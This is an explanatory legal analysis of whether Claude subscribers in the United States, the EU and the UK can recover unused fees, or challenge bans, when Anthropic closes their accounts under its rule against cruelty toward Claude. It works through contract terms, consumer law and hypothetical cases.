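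Repeated mistakes would make a stronger case, since a subscriber whose chats Claude wrongly closed every day could fairly say that the plan was worth much less than they had paid. Most people would cancel, complain to support or switch to a competitor long before they sued. Lawyers sometimes combine thousands of small claims into a class action, but here they would have to read each conversation to find out whether Claude was wrong to end it. They also don't know how many such conversations there are.

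## When a subscriber in the United States loses a paid account

A subscriber who loses an account can also lose money they already paid. Wojcik's search in late November found no report of a ban under the anti-cruelty rule, so these two cases are invented. A subscriber in Ohio buys a year of Claude Pro on Anthropic's website and spends evenings over the next two months telling Claude that it deserves to suffer. A novelist in Oregon buys the same plan on the same day and writes a prison drama with Claude. After two months, Anthropic closes both accounts for cruelty, but the novelist's ban is a mistake.

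### How Anthropic can end access

Under the American Consumer Terms, Anthropic may suspend or terminate access, including a paid subscription, "at any time without notice to you" if it believes the user has breached the terms. The Usage Policy is part of those terms, so cruelty toward Claude counts as a breach. The clause doesn't require Anthropic's belief to be reasonable, although another clause in the same terms forbids conduct that Anthropic "reasonably" believes exposes it to harm.

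Anthropic also reserves the right to modify, suspend or discontinue anyone's access without notice, and disclaims liability for doing so. It will try to give reasonable notice if it stops offering a service, but it lists "preventing abuse" among the situations where notice may not be feasible.

The terms provide no refund for a suspension. Someone on a $200 monthly plan who loses access for two weeks misses about $93 of service. The plan keeps renewing until they cancel it. A suspended subscriber who can't open their account settings can cancel by emailing customer support at least 24 hours before the last day of the paid period.

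After a termination, Anthropic may delete the user's conversations and other data, so the novelist could lose every draft that exists only in Claude. They might also worry about who owns the drafts they saved, because Anthropic transfers its rights in Claude's answers to the user "subject to your compliance with our Terms". This risk is probably small, because American copyright law doesn't protect text without a human author, so Anthropic may have few rights to keep, and it has little use for the drafts.

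Anthropic added the anti-cruelty rule partway through many annual subscriptions. The terms allow Anthropic to revise them at its discretion, and a user who keeps using Claude after Anthropic posts a revision has agreed to it. An annual subscriber who disliked the rule in October could cancel but would get no refund. They would keep access until the end of the paid year, but using it would mean accepting the rule.

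California courts put some limits on such changes. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the state's Court of Appeal refused to let a bank add an arbitration clause to existing accounts by sending customers a notice with their bills. The original contracts hadn't dealt with how to resolve disputes, so customers had no reason to expect a change on that subject. A new conduct rule is much less surprising, since Anthropic's policy already contained many conduct rules.

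### What happens to the money

Anthropic treats all payments as non-refundable unless its terms or the law provide otherwise. A subscriber whose access it terminates "due to a violation of these Terms" gets no refund. If Anthropic ends a subscription "for any other reason", it refunds the part of the fee that covers the unused time, provided the customer bought the plan on its website.

Pro costs $20 a month, or $17 a month if paid annually, according to the August 2026 prices in ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*. The wiki jc-aiwiki gives the annual price as $200, or $16.67 a month, which rounds to $17. The more expensive plans, Max 5x and Max 20x, cost $100 and $200 a month. Anthropic renamed them Max and Ultra at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

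Two months of a $200 annual plan cost $33.33, which leaves $166.67 for the other ten months. On a monthly plan, the amount left depends on the day of the ban.

| Plan bought on Anthropic's website | Time of termination | Refund after a violation | Refund for any other reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $200 a year | After 2 months | $0 | $166.67 |
| Pro, $20 a month | After 10 of 30 days | $0 | $13.33 |
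| Max, $100 a month | After 10 of 30 days | $0 | $66.67 |
| Ultra, $200 a month | After 10 of 30 days | $0 | $133.33 |

The refund therefore depends on how Anthropic classifies the termination. If it closed an account because the user had embarrassed it in the press, it could call this a business decision and return $166.67. It could also call it a response to a violation and return nothing, because its terms forbid conduct that it reasonably believes will harm its reputation. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it judges whether there was a breach and keeps the money if there was, though it probably wouldn't ban anyone just to keep $166.67.

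The wording gives the novelist a good argument for a refund. Anthropic can end access if it *believes* there was a breach, but the subscriber loses the refund only if the termination was due to *a violation*, and a mistaken belief isn't a violation. On this reading, Anthropic was allowed to close the novelist's account but owes them $166.67, because a termination without a real breach must be for some "other reason". California's Civil Code supports this reading because it requires courts to interpret a condition that causes a forfeiture strictly against the party that benefits from it.

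Anthropic would answer that "a violation" means the breach it believed in when it closed the account. That is a natural reading of two neighboring sentences, and a judge could accept it. But the novelist probably has the better argument, because Anthropic wrote both sentences and could have used the same words in each. The novelist's case is even stronger if Anthropic acted only on a suspicion, as the November version of the Usage Policy allows.

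None of this applies to someone who subscribed through an app store, because the store's terms then govern billing and refunds instead of Anthropic's. Two people who treated Claude the same way and lost their accounts on the same day could get different refunds if only one of them subscribed through an app store.

### The liability cap and the right court

Some customers lose more than the fee. The novelist might miss a publisher's deadline and lose a $10,000 advance. Anthropic disclaims liability for every kind of damages, including direct and foreseeable ones. If that disclaimer is unenforceable, Anthropic caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid in the six months before the loss arose.

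The novelist paid $200 two months before the ban, so the cap is $200. For someone who has paid monthly for at least six months, it is $120 on Pro and $1,200 on Ultra. An annual subscriber who loses an account in the eighth month has paid nothing in the previous six, so their cap is $100. That would still cover the refund for the unused months, which can't exceed $100 by then. The cap would rule out recovering nearly all of the novelist's lost advance.

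California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or willful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that this rule applies to caps on damages as well as complete exclusions, but it also held that companies may generally limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. The novelist would have to prove something like fraud or willful injury, not just a mistake, to recover the advance.

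The terms choose California law and require both sides to bring disputes in the state or federal courts in San Francisco. They don't contain a ban on class actions or an arbitration clause, which would send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge. But ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has published a record titled *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* that quotes a clause requiring American users to arbitrate individually. The record advises users to opt out within 30 days of creating an account.

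The arbitration clause isn't in Anthropic's terms. In another record on the same subject, ConductAtlas says it inferred the requirement from a truncated document. Its summary of the Claude.ai terms lists San Francisco's courts as the only place for disputes, as does the summary for its capture of 21 October 2026. The terms were still dated 8 October 2025 at that point, and ConductAtlas' *General Non-Refundability of Payments* (2026) listed no newer version in mid-November. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination* makes a similar mistake about bans, quoting a right to close accounts "for any reason or no reason" that isn't in Anthropic's terms either.

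A current lawsuit also suggests that a subscriber's dispute with Anthropic would go to court. Karl Kahn, a Claude subscriber in Washington, DC, sued Anthropic in June 2026 over how it advertised its Max plans. The *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) states that every member of the proposed class had agreed to the exclusive jurisdiction of San Francisco's courts. The case is going ahead in federal court there.

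### Good faith

California law adds a duty of good faith and fair dealing to every contract. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992) that this duty matters most when one side has discretion over the other's rights. Anthropic would be acting in bad faith if it claimed a violation it knew hadn't happened to avoid a refund. An honest mistake after a fair review of the conversations probably wouldn't be bad faith. Refusing to review them again when a customer explains about the novel would be harder to defend.

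But good faith can't override a right that the contract clearly grants. In *Carma*, the court let a landlord use an express clause to end a lease when the tenant asked to sublet, and keep the profit from the higher rent. Anthropic has an equally express right to end a subscription for any reason, so the duty of good faith is much more likely to get the novelist a refund than a restored account.

Recent claims of this kind have done badly in federal court. Musi, a music-streaming app company, sued Apple for breach of contract and bad faith after Apple removed its app from the store in response to third-party complaints. The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Apple's motion to dismiss (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Musi was a business under a developer agreement, so the case isn't a close match for a consumer who wants $166.67 back.

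Kahn's lawsuit is closer. He and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, complain that the Max plans promised five or twenty times more usage than Pro but delivered much less over a week. On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the contract and negligent misrepresentation claims proceed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. But Tse rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits in the middle of a billing period. Courts may therefore hold Anthropic to what it promised at the point of sale but let it use the powers it reserved.

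### Unfair terms and consumer statutes

A California court can refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, meaning that the customer had no real choice about it and its content is too one-sided. The customer has to show some degree of both, but more of one makes up for less of the other.

Customers don't negotiate the terms of a Pro subscription with Anthropic. According to Kahn's lawyers, new customers must tick a box accepting the Consumer Terms and the Acceptable Use Policy before they can create an account. The sentence that takes away the refund is under "General terms", long after the section on fees and payment, where a customer would look for it. However, a customer who dislikes the terms can buy a similar chatbot from another company, and courts are less sympathetic to customers who have alternatives.

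The terms are fairly one-sided. Anthropic can cut off a customer without notice, keep the fee and limit its own liability. If a customer breaks the usage rules, Anthropic can ask a court for an order against them without proving damage, but customers have no similar right. However, businesses commonly end subscriptions for serious misconduct, and a judge might think that a customer who regularly torments Claude has little reason to complain.

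The forfeited fee is easier to attack as a penalty. In consumer contracts, California law generally voids a fixed charge for a breach unless the actual damage would be very hard to calculate and the parties made a reasonable attempt to estimate it. Under Anthropic's clause, an annual subscriber who loses the account after one month forfeits $183.33, and one who loses it after eleven months forfeits $16.67. The same cruelty costs the first subscriber eleven times as much, although it does Anthropic no more harm. Anthropic would say that it isn't charging for a breach, only declining to return the price of a year's access that the customer lost through their own conduct. The penalty argument is probably the Ohio subscriber's best, but it is far from certain to work.

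California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A customer can sue under it only if they have lost money or property, and the unused fee should count. The court can order the company to return the money or change its practices, but can't award damages. Federal courts also tend to dismiss these claims when ordinary damages would be an adequate remedy. Tse dismissed Kahn and Smith's claim under this law but allowed them to amend it.

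A second state law, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, forbids unconscionable terms in consumer contracts, and a customer who wins can recover legal fees. Anthropic argued in Kahn's case that a Claude subscription was neither a good nor a service under this law. Tse rejected that argument, according to Justia's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*. He dismissed Kahn's claim because Kahn hadn't shown that he used Claude for personal purposes, but Smith's claim survived. The novelist could have the same trouble as Kahn if writing is their job.

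The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. A practice is unfair under its statute if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Small losses can count as substantial if enough people suffer them. The Ohio subscriber could have avoided the loss by being less cruel, so the commission would have a stronger case over mistaken bans. It could also have a deception case if Anthropic said it allowed dark fiction and then banned people for writing it.

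But individuals can't sue under that statute, and the Supreme Court made it harder for the commission to recover money for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Filing a complaint is free but unlikely to recover a subscriber's $166.67. The commission has at least shown an interest in bans. In February 2025, it asked the public for examples of technology platforms that had restricted users because of their speech.

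### Two precedents

No American court is known to have ruled on whether a company can ban a user for cruelty to a chatbot. The closest cases involve a virtual world and a social network.

Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, was a customer of *Second Life*, an online world where people bought virtual land with real money. Its operator, Linden Research, had advertised that users would own what they bought. In 2006, Bragg paid $300 for a piece of land. Linden decided he had exploited a flaw in its auction system, took the land back and froze his account, which held his other land and virtual money. Linden's terms allowed it to close accounts for any reason or none and denied refunds for unused subscription time.

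Bragg sued, and Linden asked the court to send the case to arbitration. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania applied California law and refused. The judge found the arbitration clause unconscionable, partly because Linden could freeze an account and keep what was in it, while the customer had to go through expensive arbitration to get anything back. The clause was also under the heading "General Provisions", where customers were unlikely to notice it. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether Linden could keep Bragg's property.

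Like Linden, Anthropic takes money in advance, decides for itself whether a customer has broken its terms, and leaves the customer to sue for a refund. But the ruling struck down an arbitration clause, and Anthropic's terms have none. Anthropic also doesn't tell subscribers that they own any part of Claude. And the ruling doesn't bind California's courts. In 2011, the same judge enforced a clause in Linden's revised terms that sent disputes to San Francisco courts, which suggests that Anthropic's choice of court would also stand.

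Twitter won the second case. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian journalist, used Twitter to promote her writing. In late 2018, Twitter added a rule against calling transgender people by the wrong gender, and a few weeks later it permanently banned her for posts that did so. She sued Twitter for breach of contract, for breaking promises she had relied on, and for violating the Unfair Competition Law. She argued, among other things, that Twitter had changed its rules without proper notice and applied the new rules to older posts.

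In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), the California Court of Appeal rejected all of these claims. It relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of their users' posts. The court reasoned that Murphy was challenging Twitter's decision about what to publish. It also found that her claims failed even without Section 230, because Twitter had reserved the right to close accounts "for any or no reason".

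The ruling is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants an account back. It is a published California appeals court decision, so the state's trial judges normally have to follow it, and Murphy's complaint about a new rule resembles one an annual Claude subscriber might make. But Murphy posted publicly on a free service, while the novelist paid and wrote in private. A private chat has no audience, so when Anthropic ends one or closes the account, it is harder to describe that as a decision about publishing.

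Section 230 applies even less well to a dispute over a refund. The novelist could accept the ban and ask only for the $166.67 that the contract promises when there has been no violation. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states let Facebook users bring contract claims over fraudulent ads because the users were relying on Meta's own promise to act against such ads. A claim for a promised refund also rests on the company's own promise, and is simpler. So *Murphy* probably decides who controls the account and leaves the novelist a reasonable claim to the money.

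### How OpenAI's terms compare

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of Anthropic's main competitors. This comparison uses OpenAI's American consumer terms that took effect in December 2024, and OpenAI may have revised some clauses since then.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for ending a paid account | A believed breach, legal duty, or any other reason | A breach that OpenAI has determined, legal duty, or possible risk or harm to someone |
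| Refund after a breach | None | None, unless the law requires one |
| Refund without a breach | Pro rata for website purchases | Promised only if OpenAI discontinues its services |
| Liability cap | Greater of $100 and six months' payments | Greater of $100 and twelve months' payments |
| Disputes | San Francisco courts | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out; small claims allowed |

In its 2026 record on non-refundable payments, ConductAtlas quoted OpenAI's promise to give advance notice and a refund if it discontinues its services, so that clause has probably not changed.

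A ChatGPT subscriber has slightly more protection against losing the account, because OpenAI can terminate it only on grounds listed in its terms. A Claude subscriber has a clearer right to a refund if the termination isn't their fault. OpenAI's terms don't expressly promise a refund when it closes an account because it sees a risk of harm but no breach. Both companies keep the fee after an alleged breach.

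The biggest difference from OpenAI's terms is that Claude subscribers keep the right to join a class action, which matters when each person has lost less than $200. OpenAI's users give up that right unless they opt out within 30 days.

### Ways to get the money back

The cheapest step is to appeal the ban to Anthropic and, if it refuses to reverse it, ask it to reclassify the termination and refund the unused months. The novelist should quote the clause about "any other reason" and explain the book. A subscriber who paid through an app store should ask the store for a refund, and the store may not consider the reason for the ban.

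The novelist could also dispute the charge with their credit card company. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can challenge a charge for services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, by writing to the card company within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. If the ban comes two months into an annual plan, the novelist may have a few weeks left or no time at all. The card networks' rules sometimes allow longer and may also help people who paid by debit card, which the Act doesn't cover.

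Anthropic would probably send the card company its terms and say that the novelist broke them. A bank employee is unlikely to read two months of prison drama to decide who is right. If the bank sides with the novelist, Anthropic could still claim that the novelist owes the money, though few companies would pursue someone over $166.67.

Small claims court is slower but lets the novelist explain the whole story to a judge. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer. The contract requires the novelist to file in San Francisco, so a trip from Oregon could cost more than the refund unless the court lets them appear by video. If the novelist sues, only Anthropic could appeal a loss, and it would get a new hearing with lawyers.

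Evidence may be the hardest part, because Anthropic has the conversations and the novelist may have lost access to them along with the account. Saved drafts, a book contract or emails to an editor would help show that the cruelty was fictional. The Ohio subscriber has no such explanation and would have to argue that the no-refund clause is a penalty. A small claims judge may not want to strike down a standard contract term over one person's subscription.

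A class action would suit that argument better. Disputes over whether each subscriber was cruel would be as hard to combine as disputes over ended chats. But whether Anthropic may keep the unused part of the fee after a violation is the same legal question for every American who bought a subscription on its website and lost it to a ban, whatever rule they broke. The Ohio subscriber could then recover part of the fee without defending how they treated Claude.

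## When a subscriber in the European Union or the United Kingdom loses a paid account

European subscribers have a better contract with Anthropic than Americans do, and stronger consumer law protects them. Anthropic can still close an account immediately for serious cruelty to Claude, and the contract lets it keep the fee for the unused months. A European court might well order Anthropic to refund that money, but would be much less likely to strike down the anti-cruelty rule.

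### The contract in force

Anthropic's European terms apply to consumers who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The latest known version took effect on 8 October 2025, and Anthropic still showed it as current in June 2026. Two older versions are also in circulation, one dated 28 September 2025 and one undated. The undated one is probably the oldest, because it mostly rules out training on private chats, while the other two allow it unless the user opts out. The clauses on bans and refunds are the same in all three.

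Under these terms, Anthropic may end a subscriber's access without notice if it believes the subscriber has "materially breached" the contract, if the law requires it, or if a security problem leaves no time for notice. To end a subscription for any other reason, it must give at least 30 days' written notice and refund the unused part.

| | United States | EEA and Switzerland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
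| Breach that allows an immediate ban | Any breach Anthropic believes in | A material breach Anthropic believes in | A material breach Anthropic believes in |
| Ending a subscription for other reasons | Refund, no notice period | Refund and 30 days' notice | Refund and 30 days' notice |
| Refund after a breach | None | None if the breach is material | None if the breach is material |
| Leaving because the terms change | No refund | Pro rata refund | Pro rata refund |
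| Liability cap | Greater of $100 and six months' payments | Greater of €100 and six months' payments | Greater of £100 and six months' payments |
| Governing law | California | Ireland, with local consumer protection | England |
| Where the subscriber can sue | San Francisco | Ireland or at home | England or at home within the UK |

As in the United States, an app store's own terms govern refunds for subscriptions bought there.

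The terms don't define "material", but in ordinary contract law a material breach is a substantial one. Anthropic would argue that any real violation of the anti-cruelty rule is substantial, since it reserves the rule for extreme cases. A subscriber could answer that the abuse cost Anthropic almost nothing and disturbed no other customer. A month of nightly abuse would probably count as material, but a single afternoon of it might not, in which case Anthropic would have to give notice and a refund.

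Anthropic's Usage Policy lets the company terminate access if it suspects any violation, while the European terms require it to believe that there was a material breach. EU law resolves doubts about a consumer contract in the consumer's favor, so the terms should prevail over the policy where they conflict.

Anthropic also reserves the right to "modify, suspend, or discontinue" a European user's access, including for trust and safety reasons. It might use this clause to suspend someone whose breach wasn't material. But subscribers who bought their plan on Anthropic's website get a pro rata refund if they want to stop after a material change to the service. A suspended subscriber could argue that losing all access is a material change and that they are owed this refund.

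The European terms forbid commercial or business use of a consumer plan, which could surprise people who use Claude for work, and they exclude liability for lost profits. A professional novelist in Dublin who writes her books on a Pro plan may already be breaking the contract, regardless of how she treats Claude. She also may not count as a consumer, since the terms define one as a person acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. In that case, she would lose most of the legal protection described below.

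New subscribers have another way to recover money. EU law lets consumers withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, and Anthropic's terms repeat this right. Anthropic then keeps only the share of the fee that covers the days already used. Someone banned on day ten of an annual plan could try to withdraw and recover nearly the whole price. Anthropic might reply that there was no longer a contract to withdraw from, but the terms don't exclude people who have broken the rules from this right.

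### Notice of the rule and the right to leave

Anthropic announced the rule on 8 October 2026, 35 days before it took effect on 12 November. In its European terms, Anthropic promises to notify users of changes that are reasonably likely to affect their use or legal rights. These changes take effect at least 30 days after the notice, with exceptions for security and changes in the law. Anthropic therefore had until 13 October to notify subscribers.

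A news post probably doesn't count as notifying a subscriber who never visits Anthropic's website. An email would count, because the terms treat messages to a user's registered contact details as legal notice. On its compliance page, Anthropic promises to email people when it updates the Usage Policy. But the promise also covers the Commercial Terms and a data-processing agreement for businesses, and not the Consumer Terms, so Anthropic may have written it for business customers.

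It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic emailed individual subscribers about the rule. Anthropic could presumably have shown them the new policy inside the product, as it did with the September 2025 terms, which took effect early for any user who acknowledged them there.

A subscriber who received no notice has a good argument that the rule doesn't bind them yet. The contract's 30-day period starts with the notice, so without one it never began. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the rule affects almost nobody, and so needed no notice, against a subscriber who had just lost an account because of it.

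The terms also let a subscriber leave after "any changes to the Terms" and get back the unused part of a fee paid on Anthropic's website. The subscriber has to tell Anthropic before the change takes effect, which was 12 November for this one. The right covers even minor changes, so subscribers could have used it whether or not they objected to the cruelty rule.

It is less certain whether a change to the Usage Policy triggers this right. The contract first defines "Terms" as the terms of service and names the policy separately as the other part of the agreement, but a later section requires users to comply with "our Terms, including our Acceptable Use Policy". An Italian or Irish judge who found both readings plausible would have to choose the one that favors the consumer, so the right to leave probably applies. The narrower reading would also have an odd result, because Anthropic could add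 any duty to the policy and an annual subscriber who objected could leave only by giving up the rest of the fee.

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770), which covers paid online services as well as downloads, gives consumers a separate right to leave. Under Article 19, a company that changes a service during the contract needs a valid reason stated in the contract, must explain the change clearly and can't charge extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the consumer may end the contract within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. For a subscriber told about the rule in October, the 30 days would end on 12 December 2026, a month after the contractual deadline.

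However, Article 19 concerns changes to the service, while the anti-cruelty rule changes what customers may do with it. A court could treat a new restriction on use as a change to the service, but the effect on most customers would still be minor. The effect would be much greater for someone who subscribed mainly to torment Claude, but few judges would be sympathetic to that person's claim.

### Whether Anthropic may set the rule

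The main European law on standard contracts is the Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13). Under Article 3, a term is unfair if the parties didn't negotiate it individually and, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Under Article 6, an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract survives if it can work without that term. Anthropic chose Irish law to govern its terms, and Ireland's Consumer Rights Act 2022 implements both this directive and the Digital Content Directive.

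The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply Article 3 in *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. To decide whether a term creates an imbalance, a national court compares it with the rules that would apply without it. To judge good faith, the court asks whether a company dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably expect that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

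The anti-cruelty rule does well on this test. Most customers would readily agree not to be cruel to Claude for no reason, because they have no wish to be and so give up very little. They might ask Anthropic to write the exceptions for fiction and research into the contract, but that objection concerns only the rule's wording.

In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held that Facebook could in principle forbid speech that German law allows, and enforce the ban by deleting posts and blocking accounts. Facebook had done both under its own hate speech standards. The court still struck down the terms because they didn't give users enough chance to respond. Facebook had other users to protect, whereas a chat with Claude is usually private. But the ruling makes it hard to argue that a company may forbid only what the law already forbids.

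The rule's vague wording is a bigger problem. Article 5 of the directive requires written terms to be in plain, intelligible language. If a term has two plausible meanings, the one better for the consumer prevails. This favors narrow readings of the anti-cruelty rule, which would protect novelists, researchers and frustrated users.

European subscribers can also rely more easily on the exceptions in the October announcement because the European terms, unlike the American and British versions, have no "entire agreement" clause that keeps outside statements out of the contract. A consumer could easily mistake those exceptions for part of the rules, as the Italian news channel Sky TG24 did. Its article *Claude, Anthropic: vietati i comportamenti crudeli verso l'Ai* (2026) said the exceptions were in the usage rules published online, but they are only in the announcement.

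Under Article 5, an unclear term is read in the consumer's favor, except when a consumer organization asks a court to stop a company from using the term at all. The court then has to consider how the company could use the words against customers in general, so a vague term may fail even if a judge could have upheld it in one subscriber's case by reading it in that subscriber's favor.

The directive's annex lists types of terms that may be unfair. Two of them are relevant to the rule:

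- point 1(j), on terms that let a company change the contract without a valid reason specified in it
- point 1(m), on terms that give the company the exclusive right to interpret the contract

Anthropic can point to its stated reasons for changing the terms, which include promoting safety and preventing abuse. But it introduces them with "for example", so the list isn't closed, and a court could find that the contract doesn't adequately specify the reasons. The right to leave with a refund helps Anthropic if it covers the policy and the subscriber was told about it, because an annual subscriber then doesn't have to stay under the new rule.

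Point 1(m) is a weaker objection. Anthropic's interpretation isn't exclusive, because a subscriber can challenge it in court.

So the rule would probably survive in both Italy and Ireland, with a narrow meaning. Even without it, Anthropic could still end a subscription by giving 30 days' notice and a refund.

### Whether Anthropic may keep the money

Point 1(f) of the annex deals with the fee much more directly. It covers terms that let a company keep money paid for services "not yet supplied" when the company itself ends the contract, which almost exactly describes Anthropic's no-refund clause. The list is only indicative, so a term on it isn't automatically unfair, but a court has to take its inclusion seriously.

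Anthropic would answer that point 1(f) is about companies that end a contract for their own convenience. Anthropic gives refunds in that situation and keeps the money only when the subscriber has committed a material breach. It might say that such a subscriber caused the loss and has no claim to the rest of the year. This is a serious argument because the first half of point 1(f) deals with a company's discretion to end the contract, but the second half contains no exception for breaches.

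The comparison required by *Aziz* also favors the subscriber. Under Article 1458 of Italy's Civil Code, ending a continuing contract for breach does not undo past performance but releases both sides from future obligations. In principle, a company would then return money it had received for future months and claim compensation for any loss it could prove. Anthropic's clause instead lets it keep that money without proving a loss. Under another sentence, the subscriber may also be responsible for Anthropic's losses, so Anthropic could keep ten months' fees and also sue.

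*Aziz* involved a clause that let a bank demand repayment of a whole loan after a missed payment. The Court of Justice told judges to ask whether the duty breached was essential to the contract, whether the breach was serious enough, and whether the consumer had a way to put things right. An annual Claude subscriber has already performed the most essential duty by paying. Their breach may still be serious, but Anthropic promises no warning or chance to stop before they lose the money. A clause that required a written warning first would be easier to defend.

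A subscriber could also rely on point 1(e) of the annex, which covers terms that make consumers who break the contract pay a disproportionately high sum in compensation. Anthropic could reply that it is only keeping a price already paid, not charging compensation. A judge who looks at the term's effect might disregard that distinction. As in the American argument about penalties, the amount has no connection with Anthropic's loss, which was probably little more than some computing time and a reviewer's wages.

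If a court finds the clause unfair, it can't replace the clause with a milder one. The Court of Justice went further in *Dexia Nederland* (2021), holding that a company that used an unfair compensation clause couldn't claim the compensation that national law would otherwise have allowed. Anthropic could therefore lose the right to deduct even a modest amount for the subscriber's breach. Anthropic would argue that *Dexia* doesn't apply because that case involved a clause that set damages, but the risk gives the company a reason to settle.

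Italy's Consumer Code, Legislative Decree 206 of 2005, strengthens the subscriber's position. Article 33 contains a similar list, but it presumes the listed terms unfair until the company proves otherwise. Three entries matter here:

| Article 33(2) | Terms presumed unfair | How it applies to a Claude ban |
|---|---|---|
| (f) | A manifestly excessive payment for the consumer's breach | Possible, if keeping the fee counts as a payment |
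| (g) | Keeping money for services not yet performed when the company withdraws | The best argument for a refund |
| (m) | Changing the contract without a justified reason stated in it | Possible, against the way Anthropic added the rule |

Entry (g) may not cover a ban for cruelty. It uses the Italian verb *recedere*, which normally means to withdraw from a contract by choice, whereas lawyers usually use *risoluzione* for ending a contract because the other side breached it. Anthropic could argue that a ban for cruelty is *risoluzione*, so the presumption doesn't apply. The subscriber would reply that Italian courts must interpret the code in line with the directive, which doesn't clearly make this distinction. If Anthropic won that point, the subscriber could still rely on the general fairness test in Article 33(1), but without the presumption.

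Article 35 of the code repeats the duty to write terms clearly and the rule that doubts about their meaning are resolved in the consumer's favor. Article 36 makes an unfair clause void, but only for the consumer's benefit, and leaves the rest of the contract in force. A judge can also raise the issue without being asked, which helps a consumer who goes to court without a lawyer.

On balance, the subscriber has the better case on the refund, though no European court appears to have ruled on the question for a chatbot. That case doesn't depend on innocence, because a subscriber who admits being cruel to Claude can still argue that ten months of unused service had value.

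### When the ban is a mistake

A wrongly banned subscriber can claim that Anthropic failed to provide what it sold. Under Article 8 of the Digital Content Directive, a service must match what consumers can reasonably expect, including in its "continuity", throughout the contract. A company's public statements help set that expectation. Anthropic has publicly called ending a chat a last resort, so a European subscriber whose chats Claude keeps closing for no good reason can argue that the service is defective.

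Article 12 of the directive also generally requires the company to prove that a continuing service met the contract while the defect was apparent. The subscriber therefore avoids much of the trouble with evidence that the Oregon novelist would have.

Article 14 lets the consumer ask the company to fix the defect. If the company can't or won't do so within a reasonable time, the consumer can claim a price reduction or, unless the defect is minor, end the contract. A consumer who ends the contract gets a refund for the defective period and the time remaining, and Article 18 requires the company to pay within 14 days. A mistaken two-week suspension of a €240 annual plan would justify a reduction of about €9.

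National law, rather than the directive, decides whether the customer's conduct justified a ban, so Anthropic can still defend itself by showing a material breach. Damages for other losses also depend on national law. Anthropic's cap on liability doesn't apply where the law forbids one, but the exclusion of lost profits would make it much harder to claim a lost book advance.

Subscribers may care more about their work than about the fee. A consumer who ends the contract because of a defect can ask under Article 16 for most of the non-personal content they provided or created, free of charge and in a common format. EU data protection law gives them separate rights over their personal data. A banned writer should ask for their drafts immediately, in case Anthropic deletes them.

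### A subscriber in Bologna

Suppose a subscriber in Bologna buys an annual plan on Anthropic's website on 1 June 2026 for a hypothetical €240. She uses it for travel plans, recipes and an unpublished fantasy novel. On 1 December, Anthropic closes her account for cruelty to Claude, when six months of the plan, worth €120, remain.

| What happened | Under the contract | With the help of consumer law |
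|---|---|---|
| She was seriously and repeatedly cruel | €0 | Good claim to €120 |
| She broke the rule, but not materially | 30 more days of access, then about €100 | The same |
| Anthropic mistook her novel for cruelty | Good claim to €120 | €120, with the burden of proof largely on Anthropic |
| She never received notice of the rule | Good argument that it didn't bind her | Supports a claim to €120 |
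| She left on 11 November because of the rule | About €132, if the policy counts as part of the Terms | Doubts about that should favor her |

If the breach was minor, Anthropic should have given her a month's notice with continued use of Claude, worth about €20, before refunding the remaining €100. If it banned her immediately, she can reasonably ask for the full €120.

A subscriber who lives in Italy can sue there instead of in Ireland. Anthropic's terms let consumers in the European Economic Area use their local courts and laws, and EU law would give the subscriber those rights anyway. Under Article 18 of the Brussels I Regulation (recast), consumers can sue a company in their home courts if it directs its business to their country. Article 6 of the Rome I Regulation preserves the protection of Italian consumer law even though the contract specifies Irish law.

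She should first write to Anthropic Ireland and ask for €120, citing point 1(f) of the annex and Article 33 of the Consumer Code. If that fails, the European Consumer Centre in Italy gives free help with complaints against companies elsewhere in the EU. She could then use the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border claims of up to €5,000 mainly in writing and doesn't require a lawyer. An Italian justice of the peace could also hear the case, and she could represent herself because the claim is under €1,100.

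Even a cheap case takes time and carries some risk, and the subscriber would recover only €120 if she won. But Anthropic might prefer to refund her, because it would have to pay someone to defend the clause, and a loss would invite claims from other European subscribers banned for any reason.

### How the United Kingdom differs

British subscribers have almost the same contract. Anthropic's UK terms also took effect on 8 October 2025, and a copy from May 2026 still had that date. They allow an immediate ban only for a material breach, give the same right to leave when the terms change, and deny a refund after a "material violation". Their wording on the Usage Policy is equally unclear.

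The UK terms say that users can sue for breach of contract if Anthropic suspends or bans them "in breach of these Terms". The sentence is close to one that section 72 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires from certain online services. It makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that a banned subscriber can't bring a claim, though it doesn't make a ban wrongful.

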